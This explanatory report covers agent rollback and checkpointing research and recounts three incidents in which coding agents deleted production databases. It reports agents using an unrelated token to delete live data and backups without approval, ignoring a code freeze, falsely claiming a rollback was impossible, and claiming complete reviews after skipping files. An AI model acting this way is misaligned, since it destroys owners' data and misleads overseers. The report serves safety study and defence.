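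A check against the world means looking directly at something such as the folder, the table or the chart window, instead of a report about it. It should be done even when there is no error message. In a study of faulty tools that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. The two swapped e-mail addresses in the database migration look plausible because both are valid addresses for the right customer.

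A reviewer can also falsely claim to have looked at evidence. In another cited study, coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the skipped files. A company that relies on agents for later review therefore needs a log, kept by the system rather than the reviewer, of which files the reviewer opened and which tests it ran.

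## Returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint

By the time a reviewer finds an error, the agent has often built a lot of work on it. A rollback removes both, but in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the restored agent would have repeated the error. A rollback therefore has to return the agent to a point before the error and give it a reason to act differently.

### Saving the files and the context together

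An agent's *context* is the text its language model reads before each decision, including the task, the agent's earlier actions and their results. The agent's *environment* is whatever those actions change, such as the files of a software project. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves both before each of the model's decisions.

AgentRewind logs every model call and tool call. After each call, it also uses git, a version-control program, to save the state of the agent's working folder in a separate store. Each saved context is therefore linked to the files as they were at that moment.

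The agent has two extra tools for going back. One lists its earlier decisions, with a summary of what it did after each and which files changed. The agent uses the other to choose a decision to return to and leave a note about the failed attempt, such as an idea that turned out to be wrong or an approach to try instead. Zhuang and colleagues call these notes *rewind memory*. AgentRewind stops the agent, undoes later edits, restores deleted files and removes new ones. It then starts a new process with the old context and all the notes so far. It reads the results of steps before the checkpoint from the log instead of running the commands again, so an e-mail sent during those steps doesn't go out twice.

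If the customer table in the database migration were a file in the working folder, rewinding from step 34 to step 10 would remove the new table from the folder and the later steps from the context. If the agent had worked out what went wrong, it would write in its note that the mapping script swapped the two addresses.

### Tests on long engineering tasks

To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 tasks adapted from five existing collections of engineering problems. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. The agent doesn't see this checklist. When it submits its work, the program describes the first unmet requirement, and the agent can try again. A run fails when five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement.

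In one task, the agent has to recover colleagues' work from deleted branches and erase passwords that leaked into the project's git history. Erasing the passwords also discards anything that no branch points to, including the lost work. An agent that erases the passwords first destroys the work permanently, unless someone has already saved a copy.

Seven models completed between 28.0% and 73.2% of the tasks with no way to go back. The researchers then compared four strategies with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, running each three times.

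| Strategy | What the agent does after a failed submission | Success, GPT-5.4 | Success, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Carries on from its current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart | Starts again with a record of its earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | Carries on, but another model approves or blocks every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | Carries on or returns to an earlier decision | 87.8% | 51.2% |

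AgentRewind's lead over the best alternative was modest on tasks with short runs and much larger on tasks with medium and long ones. Its lead over restarting with GPT-5.4 mini was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for twelve comparisons.

A task from an astronomy library shows why restarting and continuing both fall short. The agent had to repair the library and make a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately corrupt and had to stay unchanged. All three agents repaired the library, but the one that could only continue ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It made new corrupt files, but their contents didn't match the originals. The restarting agent recovered the originals each time but lost its repairs, and it still hadn't met every requirement after 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind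 made the same mistake, but it returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs and finished the task.

The safety review, which resembles per-step approval, nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, probably because it blocked acceptable actions. The reviewing model had only 4 billion parameters, and the system blocked an action whenever it couldn't read the reviewer's answer. The reviewer was also checking for unsafe actions, so it was unlikely to catch ordinary mistakes. A better reviewer might reduce the success rate much less.

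The gain from rewinding was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 78.7% of them by continuing, 70.8% by restarting and 83.1% with AgentRewind. MettleBench may favour rollback because many of its tasks include operations that the usual tools can't undo, though Zhuang and colleagues checked that every task can be solved without rollback.

The most direct evidence comes from 50 failed runs that the researchers resumed twice from identical copies of the final state. Agents that could only continue rescued 8% of the runs, and agents that could rewind rescued 30%. Both groups started from the same mistakes, so the difference is due to rewinding. Even with rewinding, 35 of the 50 runs failed again.

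In all the MettleBench experiments, a program reported to the agent that its work was wrong and described the first problem. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind needs such outside checks to recognise a stuck run. In the three-state chain, the recovery rate r depends on both finding and removing errors, and these experiments mostly measure removal. In the migration, nobody would have told the agent that the addresses were swapped.

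Agents also have to know when going back is worthwhile. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave small models a rewind command in four simulated environments, two of them puzzles, and found that it often didn't help. A model trained with one standard method solved 57.9% of Minesweeper boards without the command and 56.4% with it. When they trained a model specifically to rewind and write useful notes, its success rate rose from 58.8% to 63.5% on Minesweeper and from 76.6% to 87.5% on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player can push a box into a corner and never get it out.

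### Restoring only part of the state

Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time and ran GPT-5.4 on MettleBench again.

| What the agent gets when it goes back | Success |
|---|---|
| Old files, old context and notes | 87.8% |
| Old files and notes, but current context | 65.9% |
| Old files and old context, but no notes | 51.2% |
| Old context and notes, but current files | 43.9% |
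| No way of going back | 62.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was much worse than never going back. The agent then works from an outdated description of the files. In the migration, its context would end at step 10, before the new table existed, but the database would already contain the table with the swapped addresses. The agent might copy all the rows into that table a second time.

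Restoring the files but not the context creates the opposite mismatch. The context still includes the agent's creation of a table that no longer exists and the reasoning that led to the mistake. The experiments with planted errors suggest that such a history can cause new errors.

Without notes, the agent returns to the same context in which it made the bad decision. The researchers had set the model to always choose its most likely output, so it would usually make the same decision again. A model that chose with some randomness might do better without notes, because it would sometimes try something else.

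### Choosing how far to go back

In the astronomy task, the agent could work out which command caused the damage. After a silent error, however, it may know only that the final result is wrong. If it doesn't go back far enough, the error remains, but going back too far means repeating good work.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, divide this choice into two stages. A reviewer, which uses the same language model as the agent, examines the run whenever the agent asks for help. Otherwise, it does so every four to eight steps, or sooner if the last review raised concerns. If it decides to roll back, it writes a diagnosis of the problem. A selector then reads the run and marks a range of steps that probably contains the error. It compares short descriptions of the saved states in that range and picks the latest state without the diagnosed problem.

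Whether a rollback removes an error depends on the diagnosis. Suppose the reviewer sees the misdirected invoices at step 35. If it concludes that the mapping script swapped the addresses, the selector should return to the state before step 12. If it blames the connection to the billing system, the selector will choose a state shortly before that connection, and the swapped addresses will remain after the rollback. Yu and colleagues describe similar failures, where a wrong diagnosis returned the agent to an unproductive path.

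The method was tested on household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions for AI assistants. Its average success rate across the three was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method, depending on which of three models was used. On the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, the full method succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 70.5% when it kept notes without restoring checkpoints and 69.4% when it restored checkpoints without keeping notes. Choosing a checkpoint in two stages also worked better than choosing one in a single stage or always returning to the start.

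When the reviewer followed a fixed schedule instead of adjusting it, the agent rolled back more often (1.17 times per task instead of 0.92), but success fell to 69.0%. Some of the extra rollbacks may have discarded work that was going well.

### A restore point with a stated probability

The selector does not give a reliable probability that it has gone back far enough. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) provides one through *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases to turn rough scores into a set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

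Suppose a company has 99 failed runs in which someone has marked the decisive error. A model scores how suspicious each step looks. For each run, the company adds up the scores from the decisive error to the end and divides by the number of steps in the run. It uses the 80th smallest of the 99 results as a threshold. When a new run fails, the company adds up scores backwards from the last step, stopping before the total divided by the number of steps in the run would exceed the threshold. The agent returns to the earliest step included.

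If the new run is of the same kind as the old ones, its total, counted from its unknown decisive error, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80, in which case the backward count reaches the error before it stops and the agent goes back far enough.

The 80% guarantee holds even if the scores are useless. If every step gets the same score, a run's total depends only on what share of the run came after the error, and the company goes back by a share that was enough in 80% of past runs. Bad scores do make the rollback longer. On Who&When, the collection that supplied most of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, errors tend to come early and the scores were poor. With an 80% guarantee, the agent kept only 12% of a run there on average.

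Another version of the method excluded 31% of each run on Who&When by removing steps from the end. The remaining steps always include the first, so a rollback based on this version would restart the whole run. The version can still help a person search for the error.

Feng and colleagues tested rollback on maths problems where they had planted errors mostly near the start, middle or end of the run. They aimed for 80% and compared the method with returning to the single most suspicious step.

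| Position of most errors | Success with the conformal method | Success from the most suspicious step |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 77% | 76% |
| Middle | 68% | 67% |
| Late | 75% | 71% |

These differences are within the margin of error. With middle and late errors, the conformal method went back far enough in 81% and 82% of runs, close to its target, while the single-step method did so in 86% for both. The guarantee therefore didn't improve results here, though it lets a company choose in advance the probability of going back far enough. The runs were also short, about 8.5 steps on average, so going back too far added little work.

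The guarantee is also limited for approval errors because it covers the step that people labelled as decisive, and many errors in Who&When began earlier. An agent that returns to just before the labelled step may therefore keep the original error. The method also assumes one decisive error per run.

### How often to save

AgentRewind can save after every call because git stores only the files that changed. Copying a large database may take minutes, so a company deciding how often to do it has to weigh the time spent copying against the work it would lose in a failure.

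Let C be the time one save takes, W the working time between saves, and M the average time between failures. Saving costs C/W per minute of work. A failure happens once every M minutes on average and, if someone notices it at once, loses half an interval of work on average. The total cost per minute of work is then roughly

C/W + W/(2M)

The cost is lowest where making W slightly longer saves as much copying time as it adds in lost work. This happens when C/W² = 1/(2M), which gives

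W = √(2CM)

Computer engineers call this Young's rule. If a save takes 1 minute and failures come every 120 minutes on average, W is √240, or about 15 minutes. Saving and repeated work then add about 13% to the running time. Doubling or halving the interval raises this overhead only to about 16%, so the exact interval isn't critical. The formula leaves out the time needed to restore a checkpoint, and it works best when saves are short compared with the time between failures.

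### Errors that are already in the checkpoint

Young's rule suits crashes, which people notice immediately, but a silent error can carry into every checkpoint saved after it. In the migration, suppose the company copies the database every ten steps and keeps only the two latest copies. When the invoices go wrong at step 35, it has copies from steps 20 and 30, and both contain the swapped addresses. It has already deleted the clean copy from step 10.

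The number of copies to keep depends on how long errors go unnoticed. Suppose the company saves a copy every 15 minutes and errors take an hour to discover on average, with the same chance of discovery each minute. The next table gives the chance that every saved copy contains the error when someone finds it.

| Latest copies kept | Chance that all contain the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 42% |
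| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.8% |

A company can cover the same period with fewer copies by spacing the older ones further apart. Six copies that are roughly 15 minutes, 30 minutes and 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours old reach back further than 20 copies at 15-minute intervals. But the company may lose more good work, because it would have to return to the four-hour-old copy to undo an error made two and a half hours ago.

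It can also check the data before each save. If the check takes V minutes and finds every error, each saved copy is clean and the company needs only the latest. But nobody learns of an error until the check at the end of the interval, so an error costs the whole interval of work instead of half. The cost per minute of work becomes (C + V)/W + W/M, and the best interval is

W = √((C + V)M)

With C = 1, V = 4 and M = 120, this is about 24 minutes. Checking, saving and repeating work then add more than 40% to the running time, compared with 13% when failures are obvious at once.

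Real checks miss errors, and may miss the same error before every save, so it is safer to keep some older copies too. For example, a check that only counts the rows in the customer table would never detect the swapped addresses.

### Effects that stay after a rollback

AgentRewind restores only the agent's working folder. It doesn't undo messages, payments or changes to outside services, and it wouldn't recover a production database deleted on another server. Even inside the folder, it doesn't restore files that hold passwords.

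Going back can also make an agent repeat an outside action. Suppose the billing system charges customers' cards at step 35 as well as sending the invoices. After a rewind to step 10, the restored context has no record of the charges. Unless the agent's notes mention them, the agent will reach the billing step again and charge everyone a second time.

The same problem can occur without a rollback. If a service carries out a request but its reply gets lost, the agent sees an error and may repeat the request. *UndoBench* (2026) runs tasks with and without such faults to separate an agent's ability to recover from its ability to do the task. Wang and colleagues report that simply retrying after a lost reply duplicated outside actions in 53% of UndoBench trials.

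*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) introduces LIMBO, a test that compares an agent's actions with a complete record of what the service did. The test includes faults such as requests that take effect only after the agent has given up on them and requests that the network delivers twice. Wang and colleagues report that frontier models duplicated an action in 56% to 74% of the episodes with these faults. When the software around the agent repeated failed requests without telling the agent, the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

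Before retrying a request, an agent can check whether the first attempt worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this greatly reduced duplicates. But if the agent checks for a payment and finds none, the original request may still be on its way. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that retrying is then unsafe unless the service can recognise a repeated request.

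Services can use an *idempotency key*, a unique label attached to a request, to recognize when the same request arrives again and avoid carrying it out twice. In LIMBO, putting a key on every action that changed something lowered the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%.

The agent has to reuse the same key, but it might not if the model is left to choose. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered models a valid key and an extra one after a request timed out. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time. It is safer for the software around the agent to store the keys where a rollback doesn't erase them, and to attach them itself.

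After a rollback, that software also has to distinguish a repeated action from a corrected one. In the migration, the second round of card charges should carry the old keys so that the billing system ignores the repeated charges, but the second round of invoices needs new keys because those invoices are now going to the right people.

If an outside action was wrong, the company can sometimes take a *compensating action*, one that offsets the original, such as a refund for a double charge. Compensation doesn't erase the original event and may offset only part of the harm. For example, apologizing for sending a customer someone else's invoice doesn't undo the disclosure. Compensating actions can also fail in the same ways as other actions, so a refund needs its own key to prevent a second refund if the reply is lost and the agent retries.

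To compensate, the company must know exactly what happened, and a careless rollback can destroy that information. The table with the swapped addresses shows who received whose invoice. If the company restores the copy from step 10 and deletes the faulty table, it may no longer know whom to contact. It should save the contaminated state and a log of every outside action before restoring the copy.

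In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. They found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it, and they call rollback "the rarest capability".

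## Databases deleted by coding agents

A rollback requires a saved copy, and an agent with broad enough access can delete the copies along with the original. In three publicised accidents between July 2025 and April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live data with no attacker involved. Each owner feared for a time that the data was permanently lost, but eventually recovered it.

### A cleanup that its owner watched

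Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and other cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a *state file* and treats anything missing from the list as nonexistent.

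The steps in the next table come from Grigorev's own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

| Step | Grigorev's part | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The new site joins the Terraform setup of the course platform | He chose this against the agent's advice, to save $5 to $10 a month | One setup now covers both projects |
| About 10 p.m.: the agent runs Terraform | He let it run without going through the plan | The state file is on his old computer, so Terraform starts building everything again |
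| Terraform lists many new resources | He noticed and cancelled | Some duplicates already exist |
| The agent deletes duplicates through AWS's command line | He asked for this | He saw no problem |
| The agent unpacks an archive from the old computer | He supplied it for comparison but didn't notice the unpacking | The old state file, which lists the real course platform, replaces the new one |
| About 11 p.m.: the agent runs "terraform destroy" | He read its reason and let it go ahead | Terraform deletes the course platform, including its database |

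The first mistake was a missing state file on a new laptop, which Grigorev caught before it did any real harm. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to this setup error, but on its own it would have left him with only some unwanted duplicates. The old state file made the cleanup destructive. The agent had explained that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created, which would have been right if the file had listed only the duplicates. Grigorev would have refused the command if he had known what else the file listed, so letting it run was an approval error. He teaches Terraform, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so lack of expertise doesn't explain the error.

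The cleanup was meant as a repair, but it took the run from a few spare servers to a deleted database.

Grigorev noticed almost at once because the course platform was down. He found no nightly snapshots, because the deletion had removed them too. Around midnight, he paid for faster AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. Half an hour later, AWS staff found a snapshot he couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows of course answers. AWS took its nightly snapshot at 2 a.m., so up to 21 hours of later submissions could have been missing, but Grigorev reports no gap. Without that snapshot, he would have permanently lost the records of older courses.

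### A token in an unrelated file

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Nobody had approved the deletion. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's *staging environment*, a test version of the live system. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single request, which took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it.

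Crane had made his own mistake earlier by storing the token. He had created it to add and remove web domains, and he says he would never have kept it if he had known it could also delete volumes. Someone who stores a token approves in advance every request it permits, including requests they have never thought of.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but the model wrote it afterward, and it may not describe what led to the request.

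Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

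On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that PocketOS recovered all its data. He explains that the request had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, is also dated 27 April but lists "significant data loss". Counting permanent losses from such entries would wrongly include this one.

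### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. He declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. The agent deleted a database anyway, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin reported the deletion on 18 July.

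The underlying mistake was SaaStr's assumption that the test and live versions of the app used separate databases, when on Replit they shared one. The agent ran the destructive commands after its queries returned no data. Lemkin's refusal had no effect because it was only text in the agent's instructions, and SaaStr says that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. An overseer can spot every bad step and still fail to prevent it if the software doesn't enforce her refusals.

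The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. On 19 July, he found that the rollback worked (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's statement. An owner who believes such a statement in an emergency can overwrite what remains and make a recoverable loss permanent.

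Replit responded by giving the test and live versions of an app separate databases and restricting the agent to the test database by default. With this setup, the same commands would have deleted only test data.

### Losses that looked permanent

The next table compares what each owner thought he could restore with what came back.

| Accident | What seemed restorable | What came back | Harm that remained |
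|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Nothing | The database, after 24 hours | A day offline and a higher AWS bill |
| PocketOS | A three-month-old backup | All the data, about three days later | A weekend of disrupted rentals and manual work |
| SaaStr | Nothing, according to the agent | The database, by 19 July | Lost working time |

A few publicised accidents can't show how often coding agents delete databases, because nobody knows how many agents with similar access did no harm or how many deletions went unreported. The recoveries may be unusual too, since Grigorev paid for urgent help and Crane complained publicly to Railway's chief executive. Even in a random sample of three cases, a true recovery rate of 37% would produce three recoveries about one time in 20.

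Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another Railway customer made the same kind of request with less success. In the forum post *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes and does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the conversation ended there. If Railway had a disaster copy of that volume, the data might have been recoverable, and the loss may have become permanent because nobody looked for the copy.

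Calculating how often agents act destructively requires counting harmless runs too. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal simulations, the rate of destructive behaviour was 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. This suggests that the newer model was about six times as likely to act destructively in the simulations, but it doesn't show how often customers lose data.

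### What makes a deletion reversible

A backup has to be stored where the command that deletes the original can't delete it too. At DataTalks.Club and at PocketOS, after a single command, neither the database nor its backups were visible to the owner, and only the provider could find another copy. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, in storage that preserves earlier versions of deleted files. Because he had never fully tested restoring a backup, a program now builds a new database from the latest one every night and runs a query on it.

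Backups should be stored outside anything the agent can delete. In the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, one user suggests keeping backups in a Railway storage bucket. Such a bucket survives the deletion of a database volume, but it is deleted if someone deletes the whole project. If the agent's token gives it access to the project, the backup should be in another account.

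Delayed deletion gives the owner time to notice. Before May 2026, Railway waited 48 hours when someone deleted a volume through its dashboard, but not when a program made the request. Railway's staff confirmed this in a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the delay now applies to both. In the three-state chain, the delay keeps b at zero for two days after a deletion, so whether the data survives depends on how soon the deletion is detected.

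The next table gives the chance that an owner notices a deletion in time, assuming he is equally likely to notice it at any moment until he does.

| Time the provider keeps deleted data | Noticed after 1 day on average | Noticed after 1 week on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 63% | 13% |
| 2 days | 86% | 25% |
| 60 days | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

People soon notice when a busy website loses its database, so two days would have been enough for Grigorev and Crane. An archive that someone opens once a month needs much longer. ScyllaDB, which also used to delete backups along with a customer's database cluster, now keeps them for one day by default and for up to 60 days on request. A program can set the period to zero, so an agent with that permission could delete the cluster and its backups together. Railway's delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect data deleted inside a volume. One customer,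 docrocket-mad, deleted part of a database that way and had to ask Railway to search its disaster-recovery copies (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*).

An agent can delete only what its credentials allow. Crane complains that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single environment in one project, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. A token limited to staging should have stopped the request for the live volume. Crane also wants tokens limited by operation, so that a token for web domains couldn't delete any volume.

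Grigorev has switched on deletion protection in both AWS and Terraform. Anyone with enough access can switch it off, so it mainly protects against accidental commands. It may be less effective against agents, which often try another method when one fails. Grigorev's agent turned to Terraform when it couldn't finish the cleanup through AWS's command line, and Crane's agent searched for a token. Grigorev has therefore also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

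Steps that are each harmless alone can also combine to delete the last copy of the data. Unpacking Grigorev's archive deleted no cloud resources, and destroying a list of duplicates would have been safe, but together the two steps deleted the course platform. Similarly, suppose an agent proposes deleting old snapshots at step 5 to save money, and the overseer approves because the live database is intact. At step 40, it proposes deleting and rebuilding the database, and she approves because she remembers the snapshots, which are now gone. To catch the problem, she needs a current list of the remaining copies each time the agent proposes a deletion.

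Before destroying anything, Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for someone to type "yes". According to Grigorev's timeline, his command used automatic approval, which skips this confirmation. The list would have included the course database.

### Asking before consequential actions

OpenAI has measured how reliably its agents ask such questions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of Operator, an agent that used a web browser to shop, send e-mails and do other everyday tasks. Without safeguards, the agent made 13 errors in 100 such tasks. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an e-mail to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Because there were only five of these errors, their true rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from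 about 2% to 11%.

OpenAI then trained Operator to ask the user before actions such as sending an e-mail or completing a purchase. On 607 test tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. The next table adds figures from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The last row comes from Tabbit's summary of a later OpenAI card.

| Model | All consequential actions | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
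|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 92% | not given | not given |
| ChatGPT agent | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% | 99% |

OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate because of flaws in the test, and it used a new test for GPT-5.4, so the rows don't show a reliable trend. In these tests, the models almost always asked before a payment and somewhat less often before other actions.

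Asking the user for confirmation prevents harm only if the user notices the mistake. The share of mistakes stopped is the chance that the agent asks, multiplied by the chance that the user then refuses. OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, close to the 92% expected if users caught every mistake it asked about. If users caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with planted commands, confirmations would stop about 12.5% of the mistakes. Operator's users may do better, since Operator asks about fewer actions and uses plain language. But Grigorev had also seen a plain explanation of the destroy command before it ran, and he still needed the names of the resources it would delete.

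OpenAI also tests whether coding agents avoid destroying data by accident. It found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits, so it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.76 for the previous model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.86, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, according to Tabbit. OpenAI reports that potentially destructive actions became significantly less likely with GPT-6 Astra in browsing and workplace tests.

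A harder test, which resembles Grigorev's cleanup, requires the agent to undo its own changes at the end of a long run without damaging the user's work. GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 for undoing its changes perfectly and 0.53 for preserving the user's work, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.01 and 0.08. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the scores don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use. An overseer who catches an error and tells the agent to clean up should still check what the cleanup will delete before approving it.
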